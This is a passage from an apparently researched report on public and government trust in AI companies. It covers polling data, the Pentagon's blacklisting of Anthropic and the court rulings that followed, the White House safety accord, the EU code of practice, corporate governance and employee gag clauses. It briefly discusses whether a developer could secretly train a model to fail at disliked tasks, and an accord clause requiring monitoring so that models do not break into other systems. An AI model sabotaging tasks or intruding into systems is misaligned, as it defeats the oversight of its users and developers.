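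The nuclear power industry may be a closer parallel. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who credits the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, with greatly reducing the risk of accidents after it began inspecting plants. Frontier AI likewise has only a handful of leading companies. But regulation had limited competition between the nuclear companies, so they had less to lose by being careful. Their safety body was also backed by a government regulator, which once ordered a shutdown after the body passed on its findings.

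## What the public believes about AI companies

Few Americans trust AI companies to make the big decisions about AI, although about half of adults use the companies' chatbots. How much trust pollsters find depends heavily on the question they ask.

### The main surveys

The Pew Research Center, a polling and research organisation in Washington, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and published the results in June. It asked how much confidence they had "in U.S. companies to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) reports that 2 per cent had a great deal of confidence, 6 per cent quite a bit, 25 per cent some, 38 per cent not too much and 21 per cent none. The share with little or no confidence was 59 per cent, the same as in August 2024. In addition, 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the US government's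 ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent.

In a much larger survey commissioned by Anthropic, YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Anthropic (2026) reported that only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology's development and use, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The federal government got 20 per cent and independent experts 43. An AI company has little to gain from publishing such a result, though it does suit Anthropic's case for mandatory testing by outsiders, which the company restated in the same announcement. The other 85 per cent include people who answered "don't know" or skipped the question, so they don't necessarily all distrust AI companies.

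*Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports on Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University, found that 27 per cent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025. Among people under 30, that share fell from 30 to 20 per cent, and the share who did not trust businesses at all rose from 29 to 41 per cent. But "businesses" includes banks that use AI to screen loan applications, so this is weaker evidence of what people think about the companies that develop AI.

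In its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults to compare industries. Of these, 27 per cent thought AI companies did more good than harm, and 37 per cent thought the opposite. Respondents rated AI companies about as well as oil and gas companies (25 and 40 per cent), better than social media companies (16 and 51) and worse than banks (38 and 20).

Small differences in wording can change the ranking. In May 2026 the polling company Morning Consult asked 1,048 US adults whom they trusted to use AI responsibly. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the results as net trust, the share who trust an institution minus the share who don't. AI companies scored −14 and the federal government −28, whereas in Anthropic's survey the government ranked slightly ahead. The results are compatible because Morning Consult asked about using AI, while Anthropic asked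 about deciding how to develop and use it. People can expect the government to use AI badly and still prefer that it, rather than the companies, settle disputes. In Verasight's survey, 49 per cent wanted the government to have the final say in disputes about AI safety, and only 15 per cent wanted the companies to.

### Trust in the product, in competence and in motives

When people say they trust or distrust AI, they may be thinking of the product, the company's competence or its motives. A driver may trust a car to start every morning but doubt that the manufacturer understands its new battery, or would recall the car if the battery proved dangerous. For large risks, competence and motives matter most, and a good product is only weak evidence of either.

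The Sentience Institute, a non-profit research organisation, surveyed 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023 and asked separately about competence and motives. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) includes the exact questions. The table shows them beside two of Verasight's questions.

| What people were judging | Statement | Survey | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
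| Product | AI tools give me accurate information | Verasight, 2026 | 45% |
| Competence | The creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions | Sentience Institute, 2023 | 27% |
| Motives | The creators of large language models put safety over profits | Sentience Institute, 2023 | 23% |
| Motives | The rules that AI companies propose are mainly meant to protect the public | Verasight, 2026 | 9% |

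The surveys are three years apart and offered different answer options, with the Sentience Institute including "not sure", so the exact gaps don't mean much. Bullock and colleagues scored a "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7, and the average score on safety and profits was 3.19. With 23 per cent saying yes, that average implies that about half said no and a little over a quarter were unsure. The respondents also answered before Anthropic and most other companies had published a safety framework.

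Bullock and colleagues then averaged the answers about competence and motives with those to a general question about trusting companies. People who scored higher on this combined measure also tended to trust chatbots and other AI systems more. The correlation was 0.67, which means trust in the companies accounts for about 45% of the variation in trust in the technology. Some people may therefore trust one without trusting the other.

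When Morning Consult showed people statements about AI companies, 24 per cent agreed that the products help people to work more effectively, but only 13 per cent agreed that the companies sincerely want to limit harm, and 12 per cent that their leaders are generally credible and trustworthy. More than twice as many, 28 per cent, agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies. Most respondents endorsed neither statement about the leaders, and no favourable statement got more than 31 per cent, so the 88 per cent who did not agree that the leaders are trustworthy do not necessarily think they are dishonest.

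Many people are suspicious of the companies' motives. When Verasight asked about proposed rules, 43 per cent thought the proposals were mainly for the companies' benefit and 9 per cent thought they were mainly for the public's. Another 15 per cent thought both motives counted equally, and 33 per cent weren't sure.

### Why opinions of individual companies differ

Every year the Harris Poll and Axios rank the reputations of the 100 companies that Americans mention most. The poll surveyed 18,523 people between 13 February and 3 March (Harris Poll, 2026). Only people who said they were familiar with a company could rate it, which left about 325 raters for each. Axios reported that Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th.

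In the Harris Poll, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. The poll changed its scoring between those years, but Axios (2026) puts the average effect on a company's score at 0.1 points. Anthropic's gap was 1 point in 2026, which The Washington Times (2026) noted was its first year in the poll.

With so few raters, Anthropic's true gap could be several points. If 130 raters came from each party, and individual scores were typically about 20 points from the average, the margin of error on the gap would be roughly 5 points either way. OpenAI's gap is too large to be due to chance in sampling.

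Axios suggests that President Trump's enthusiasm for AI reassured Republicans, while younger voters, who lean left, worry about entry-level jobs. Anthropic's quarrel with the Trump administration over military use of its models may have helped it with Democrats. Pew's results support a political explanation. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report that Republicans and Democrats had almost equally low confidence in US companies in 2024. By 2026, 65 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans lacked confidence, also a gap of 12 points. OpenAI's gap therefore doesn't need an explanation specific to OpenAI, and it is hard to think of a change in safety testing that would reassure one party and alarm the other.

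Anthropic's high rank seems to conflict with a survey of Americans aged 18 to 34 that Generation Lab ran for CNBC in August. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports that more than three in four did not trust Dario Amodei to act responsibly with AI, compared with roughly 70 per cent for Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg. One likely reason is that many respondents had never heard of Amodei. Someone who must say whether they trust a stranger will sensibly say no, whereas that person could not have rated Anthropic in the Harris Poll.

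In Morning Consult's figures, how Anthropic compares with OpenAI depends on whether people without an opinion are counted. In March and April 2026, 17 per cent of adults trusted Anthropic to do the right thing, 9 per cent didn't, and 73 per cent had no opinion. For OpenAI the figures were 32, 23 and 44. Net trust was therefore almost the same, at 8 points for Anthropic and 9 for OpenAI. Among people who had an opinion, though, 65 per cent trusted Anthropic and 58 per cent trusted OpenAI.

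People also judge an AI company by what else they know about its owner, which they can do without knowing how the company tests its models. Axios' *Americans don't trust social media companies with AI* (2024) found that Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI had an advantage over Meta, ByteDance and X, which people knew mainly for social media. Google's Gemini was the only leading AI brand to gain much trust in the United States in the year to April 2026, and Morning Consult thinks Google's reputation for search has helped it in Japan.

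### Differences between countries

Morning Consult also compared trust in ChatGPT across 28 countries and concluded that distrust is almost entirely limited to the rich English-speaking ones. Net trust was 18 points in the United States, 11 in Britain, 7 in Australia and 3 in Canada. These four averaged about 30 points less than the other countries, which included Nigeria at 80 and India at 73.

This overstates the importance of language. Sweden and the Netherlands scored about 10, below Britain, and France scored only 2 points more than the United States. Most of the 30-point gap comes from high scores in Africa, Asia and South America. The trends fit the language explanation better. Trust in ChatGPT fell over the year in the United States, Canada and Australia, and rose in the other countries for which Morning Consult reports a change, though these include Britain.

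Some of the enthusiasm elsewhere may be due to who was surveyed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that online surveys in emerging economies can include too many young, urban and educated people, and gives Nigeria as an example from another study. Americans' distrust extends beyond AI companies. Stanford HAI reports that only 31 per cent trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the comparison, against 81 per cent in Singapore.

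### Why people use products from companies they distrust

In Pew's survey, 49 per cent of US adults used chatbots, up from about a third in 2024, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence in the companies. These groups must overlap by at least 8 per cent of adults, and Verasight's results by age suggest that the real overlap is much larger. Among people under 30, 84 per cent used AI tools at least occasionally, compared with 66 per cent of those over 65. The younger group was also more suspicious, with 53 per cent saying that the companies' proposed rules mainly served the companies, compared with 39 per cent of the older group.

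Using a chatbot takes very little trust in the company behind it. Someone who asks for a recipe risks little more than a bad meal, and can usually see whether the recipe makes sense. They can't tell whether the company has protected its model weights against theft, but giving up the chatbot wouldn't make them any safer if the weights were stolen.

Some people also have little choice about using AI. Among employed adults, 38 per cent used chatbots for work, where a manager may expect it, and 60 per cent of all adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. Distrust does keep some people away. Of those who didn't use chatbots, 54 per cent said worries about their personal information were a major reason.

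Heavy use doesn't seem to make people want less oversight. About 6 per cent of the Americans in Anthropic's survey used AI every day both at work and at home. They trusted AI companies more than other people did, perhaps because enthusiasts are more likely to become heavy users. But 74 per cent of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71 per cent of the public. A company therefore can't treat its number of users as evidence that people trust it with large risks.

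### What public opinion is evidence of

Polls are poor evidence of whether a particular company is trustworthy, because most respondents know very little about its safety practices. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 30 per cent chose the government, 14 per cent chose Anthropic, and 56 per cent said they didn't know enough about the situation.

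Most people would probably have given the same answers if the company they were asked about had been more careful. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause on 24 February 2026, while the Harris Poll was still collecting ratings, and still came 15th, though some of the ratings were from before that date. The chief executives' calls in September to slow down had no obvious effect either. In February, 63 per cent of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported a figure of 64 per cent in October, from a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

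Companies disclose little that the public could use to judge them. Just Capital's *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* compared a March 2026 survey of 2,012 adults with the disclosures of 110 large companies. Preventing harm, deception and manipulation was among the public's three highest priorities, but only 16 of the companies mentioned it. Most of the 110 don't develop frontier models. The ones that develop them publish more, including safety frameworks, but few members of the public will read those.

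People may also distrust AI companies for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. In Morning Consult's survey, 39 per cent agreed that AI products had spread misinformation and 38 per cent that they threatened jobs, but only 20 per cent saw a real risk to human civilisation. People do worry about large risks when a pollster names them. In Verasight's survey, 48 per cent were very concerned about AI helping to develop biological or chemical weapons. Still, someone who told Pew that they had no confidence in AI companies may have been thinking of layoffs, in which case better protection against weapons would not have changed their answer.

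General distrust can still be reasonable. A person can know that OpenAI makes money by releasing models without having read its test results, just as a used-car buyer has reason to be wary of a dealer's assurances before learning anything about that dealer. The records of the chemical industry and the Business Roundtable support the same caution. But this caution applies equally to every AI company, so people still need evidence about each one to tell which are trustworthy.

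Nearly three times as many people in Anthropic's survey trusted independent experts as trusted AI companies. One would expect this if they were thinking about who profits, though the word "independent" may have influenced their answers. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, likewise found that people preferred scientific organisations and government regulators to technology companies as the bodies to decide on advanced AI. Some of the distrust may be general, since the only people Morning Consult's American respondents trusted on balance to use AI responsibly were themselves, their families and their friends.

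Polls are better evidence of what people want done. In Verasight's survey, 89 per cent supported making AI companies publish safety test results for their most powerful systems, and the same share supported independent reviews before release. Such measures are easy to support when the question doesn't mention any drawbacks. The survey also found that 81 per cent wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system, yet 67 per cent in an earlier Pew survey had little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI. If the surveys are accurate, at least 48 per cent of adults hold both views.

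## Governments deciding whether an AI company is a safe partner

A government that wants to use an AI company's models has to decide whether to trust the company, while citizens can say they don't know enough to judge. Citizens mainly need to know whether the company will protect the public from harm, but a government also needs to know whether the company will deliver what it sold, obey the law, keep secrets and leave policy to the government. If a company refuses to help with surveillance, someone who fears surveillance may be glad, but an official may think a supplier is trying to make policy.

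Until early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, seemed satisfied with Anthropic. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic let national security users do things it forbade ordinary customers to do, such as offensive cyber operations. But its terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

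### The refusal and the blacklisting

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. He thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

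Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. On the 26th Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. According to the German broadcaster DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote on social media the same day that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement.

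So the two sides disagreed more about who should decide what the military does than about what it should do. The Pentagon would have given up little by accepting the limits if it really had no interest in those uses, and Anthropic could have dropped them with little loss if it had trusted the law to prevent abuse.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said no military contractor could do business with it. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, knew of no American company that had received one before. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, so Anthropic's refusal did not keep advanced AI from the military.

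### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. Michael had written a four-page memo warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. But the government didn't rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot reach a model after handing it over, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

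Lin wrote that this left only one factor unique to Anthropic, "trust". Government lawyers had told the court in March that they doubted Anthropic was a "trusted partner" (Frenkel, 2026). Lin found that this distrust rested largely on Anthropic airing the dispute in the press. She also found it hard to reconcile with an email Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation. Michael wrote that he thought the two sides were "very close here" to a contract.

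In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two to one on 25 September. The case concerned a 2018 law that defines risk more broadly, covering "any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its use. Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic said it had no remote off switch. The majority answered that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic shapes each one in training.

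Judge Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and similar words in the law and concluded that it meant deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to give the secretary what he wanted or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

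The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the laws define the risk differently and the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition. But they disagree about why the Pentagon acted. The majority thought it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and the government could point out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty. Lin answered that the limits had also been in the contracts for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. Her explanation fits the public denunciations better, though the refusal was surely part of the reason.

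On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported its argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The label still stands. It keeps Claude out of defence contracts, according to MeriTalk, but civilian agencies regained access in April.

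### Integrity at a price, or an unreliable supplier

Anthropic's admirers have a good case for calling the refusal integrity. Hegseth had specified the penalty beforehand, and the company later estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. By the usual test of a costly signal, the refusal is strong evidence of integrity. Anthropic was also defending terms that the Pentagon had already accepted. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, even though their employers stood to gain from its exclusion.

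But the refusal also won Anthropic admirers, and Michael accused it of using the negotiations for public relations. A critic in Small Wars Journal calls its virtue selective, because Amodei predicts that AI will destroy many jobs while Anthropic sells AI as fast as it can. The dates support a similar complaint, since Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause on 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth. In a single week, it gave up one principle that might have made it fall behind the frontier and risked billions of dollars to keep another. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will insist on limits to what customers do with Claude, but much weaker evidence that it would hold back a dangerous model.

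The Pentagon's case doesn't depend on Anthropic having acted in bad faith. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in the operation. Michael took this as a sign that the company might cut off its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

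Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had offered to make exceptions to the limits if the military phoned for permission at the time. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander can hardly plan an operation around a call to a private company. The America First Policy Institute's *In Claude We Trust?* adds that the limits were so vague that they could give Anthropic authority over the defence of the country. This argument is serious even for people who like these limits, because voters can remove a government but not Amodei, and another company might refuse to support a war that most voters favoured.

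The argument justifies buying from someone else, as Anthropic's lawyer told the judges in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so. The appeals majority accepted that the Pentagon could go further, because contractors use Claude too and examining every use would have been slow. That reasoning supports keeping Claude out of defence work, but not Hegseth's original order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* notes that the government has since acknowledged that contractors may use Claude commercially.

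The refusal is also poor evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models. A company planning sabotage would do better to sign the contract and secretly train the next model to fail at the tasks it disliked. The government's lawyers said Anthropic could secretly alter Claude regardless of the contract, so, as Lin pointed out, accepting the terms would not have removed the danger. The same concern applies to every supplier whose models nobody can fully inspect, including suppliers that accept the government's terms without objection.

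### What Anthropic knew about the war in Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that Claude was still running on the Pentagon's classified systems. Lawfare took the six-month phase-out as a sign that the government did not really see Claude as an urgent danger. The length of the phase-out may also mean the military couldn't replace Claude faster, which would be a reason to worry about depending on it.

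Maven, a targeting system made by the contractor Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike.

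His answer is consistent with the evidence in Lin's case. Anthropic can't see what the military types into Claude, and its limits are set only by contract, with no technical means of enforcing them. This should reassure anyone who fears that Anthropic would interfere in the middle of a battle. But it also means the public has to trust the Pentagon, not Anthropic, to respect the limits, which is less reassuring for people who admire them.

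The limits were also narrower than many admirers probably assumed. If a person approved the strike on Minab, Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare would not have applied, even if Claude had helped to choose the target. Anthropic said in its February statement that it had never objected to a particular military operation. To take responsibility for how the military uses Claude, the company would at least need to find out afterwards what Claude had done. But when one of its executives asked about the Maduro operation, the Pentagon treated the question as a reason to distrust the company.

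### The White House accord

On 29 September, four days after the appeals ruling, Amodei was back at the White House to sign a safety agreement with Trump. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed it too. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's name for all AI, asks for four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

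- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including the risks of cyber, biological and chemical attacks, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
- A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

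Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). It also had no deadlines at first. On 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by the end of the month. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

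The dates are an improvement, since a company that has not hired an auditor by January will clearly have missed a deadline. The accord is also more specific about auditing than the White House commitments of 2023. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet all three December deadlines by making appointments and announcing a plan, without making any model safer.

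Trump defended self-policing by arguing that the models are complex and hard for outsiders to examine. Governments often do lack the expertise, but the accord itself relies on outside auditors. Mark Zuckerberg said the accord was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center answered that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Since Trump opposes new federal legislation and Congress is deadlocked, the realistic alternative in September may have been no agreement.

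Michael, who called Anthropic "a hostile party" in March, is now a vice-chair of the task force that agreed on the dates. A government can, without contradiction, distrust a company as a military supplier and trust it to test its own models. But it is odd that the government applied the weaker check to the greater risk. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company might alter a model, while the White House accepted a promise, with no penalty for breaking it, as protection against catastrophes that could affect everyone.

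The administration also has a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models, set up to support an executive order of 2 June, but keeps the terms confidential. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump to publish them. Until he does, outsiders can't judge whether the government has good grounds for trusting the companies.

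### The EU's code of practice

The European Union also asks AI companies to sign a voluntary document, the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the code describes one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, a law that requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the largest risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Under the code's safety chapter, a company gives the Commission's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each new model's risks, and in most cases has outsiders evaluate the model.

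According to its guidance, the Commission will focus on whether companies that sign the code follow it. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the law in some other way, and should expect more requests for information. The Commission may also count commitments under the code in a company's favour when setting a fine. It said that during the first year it would regard signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

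| | White House accord | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the promise | None | The AI Act, which binds companies whether or not they sign |
| Who receives the safety reports | The company's own board committee | The Commission's AI Office |
| What signing brings | Goodwill from the administration | A clearer standard and fewer requests for information |
| Penalty | Embarrassment | Under the Act, fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

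Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral signed the code in 2025. Mistral had not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul, so the code may have drawn a commitment from it that public pressure had not. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Fourteen months later it signed the White House accord. Meta may prefer promises nobody can enforce, but the accord is also two pages long and asks for much less, and the Act applies to Meta in Europe even though it didn't sign the code.

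### Promises as grounds for lighter oversight

Regulators have decent reasons to go easier on a company that has made detailed promises. They have few staff, and a precise commitment shows them what to inspect and avoids arguments about what a vague law requires. A company may also report problems sooner if it expects the regulator to treat them as honest difficulties. Finally, some reward for making commitments offsets the disadvantage of promising a lot while critics record every failure.

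A careless company will also sign the code if signing means less scrutiny, and less scrutiny can make it profitable to break the rules. Suppose a company with $50 billion in turnover could save $300 million by skipping some required tests, but would pay the maximum European fine of $1.5 billion if caught. With a 30 per cent chance of being caught, its expected fine is $450 million, so it has reason to run the tests. If the regulator trusts signatories and inspects them less, the chance might fall to 10 per cent. The expected fine would then be $150 million, and the company would gain by signing the code and breaking it.

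A regulator can sensibly spare a signatory some paperwork if it still inspects the company's models as often. The Commission's approach can work this way, because it keeps its legal powers to demand documents and test models. The White House has no comparable powers under its accord, so a company that breaks the accord risks only its reputation, however closely it is monitored.

Officials can also misjudge whom to trust. Lin found that the government's distrust of Anthropic rested largely on the company's public criticism. If officials can ease the rules for companies they trust, companies have a reason to keep quiet to stay on good terms with them. That would make it harder for officials to learn about large risks, since the people who build the models are often the first to see a danger. In Lin's case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's measures would discourage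 professional debate. Requiring every developer to pass inspections, whether or not officials like the company, would give companies less reason to keep quiet.

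## Checks that do not depend on goodwill: company structure, employees, outside assessors and law

Several checks on a company can work without anyone trusting its intentions. Inspectors can catch carelessness, directors can dismiss a chief executive, employees can report what they have seen, outside assessors can read internal data, and courts can punish false statements. How much protection these checks give depends on what they can detect, what they can stop and who can disable them.

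| Check | Can detect | Can stop | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company structure | What managers tell the directors | Almost anything, by replacing the managers | Whoever can change the company's rules; in practice, also staff and investors who revolt |
| Employees | Most problems, often first | Little directly, though they can report, refuse or resign | The company, through contracts and dismissals |
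| Outside assessors | What the company lets them see | Nothing directly | The company, by ending their access |
| Law | False statements and breaches that come to light | Repeated breaches, through fines and lawsuits | Legislators, or officials who choose not to enforce it |

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' vote

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to weigh its shareholders' interests against developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). This status mainly protects the directors. They can give up profit for safety with less fear that shareholders will sue them, but they don't have to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike this balance, so the victims of an epidemic could not. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2 per cent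 of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a stronger check. Fortune reported from Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public that the trustees elect a majority of the board and are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly. Since the board can dismiss the chief executive, the trustees have an indirect way to stop a dangerous project. This could be slow, because they would have to hear about the project, replace any directors who disagreed with them and wait for the new board to act.

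The seven co-founders control almost every other shareholder decision. Through their own holding company, they hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that Dario Amodei owned about 2 per cent of Anthropic and that the other founders had roughly equal stakes. Together, these stakes come to about 14 per cent, so the founders have more than three times the votes that their ownership alone would give them. They lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

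The founders' vote protects Anthropic from investors who want it to release models faster. But if the founders themselves decided to take a reckless risk, outside shareholders could not outvote them, and only the trust could step in.

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch suggested that Anthropic's trust might be powerless. The company had said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent, but it had not published the agreement or the size of the required majority. The trustees would be weak if the people they might obstruct could rewrite their powers. The agreement also lets the company, and groups of long-standing shareholders with enough stock, enforce the trust's terms, and some readers saw this as a second way to pressure the trustees.

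Anthropic's defence was that the trust was an experiment and needed a way out in case it went wrong. That is reasonable, since the public didn't elect the trustees either, and it would be dangerous if nobody could ever overrule them. A shareholder could also use enforcement to protect the mission from trustees who neglected it. And the trust has used its main power, for example by appointing the technology executives Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings to the board.

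In the 2026 structure, the trust's power has no end date, but a vote can still amend it. If the founders' share counts in that vote, investors could no longer abolish the trust without the founders' support. This would make the trust safer from investors but more dependent on the founders.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's board, so "powerless" is too strong a word for it, but its appointments don't show what the trustees would do in a serious conflict with management. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and outsiders can't tell whether the trustees accepted the change or failed to prevent it.

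### OpenAI's foundation

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its original non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, with a stake of about 26 per cent in a new public benefit corporation that runs the business. The foundation's influence comes more from its right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors than from that stake.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose the change on certain conditions. On questions of safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also order the company to fix a problem or halt the release of a model. Anthropic's trust has no comparable power over a particular model, so on paper OpenAI is better set up to stop a dangerous release.

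When OpenAI's new structure began, everyone on the foundation's board also sat on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chaired the safety committee. A foundation can hardly hold a company's directors to account when they are also its own directors. OpenAI's board crisis of 2023 also showed that staff and investors can undo a decision the directors had the authority to make. Under the new structure, though, two state attorneys general could take OpenAI to court if it ignored the conditions, and employees could not force them out by threatening to join Microsoft, as they had threatened to do in 2023.

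### What employees may say

Until May 2024, employees who left OpenAI could lose a lot of money by criticising it. Kelsey Piper, then at Vox, reported that the company asked them to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it or reveal that the promise existed. If they refused, they could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

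Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he hadn't known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents, some with his signature, that allowed OpenAI to take shares back. His signature doesn't prove that he lied, because a chief executive can sign papers without studying them. But the threat could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out. OpenAI removed the clause from its exit papers and released former employees from the promise unless it bound both sides.

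Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. In July 2024 a co-founder acknowledged this, said the practice conflicted with the company's mission, and promised not to enforce the clauses against anyone who raised safety concerns. This was a milder case, since Anthropic had not threatened people's earned shares, but a former employee who believed the clause was binding would still have kept quiet.

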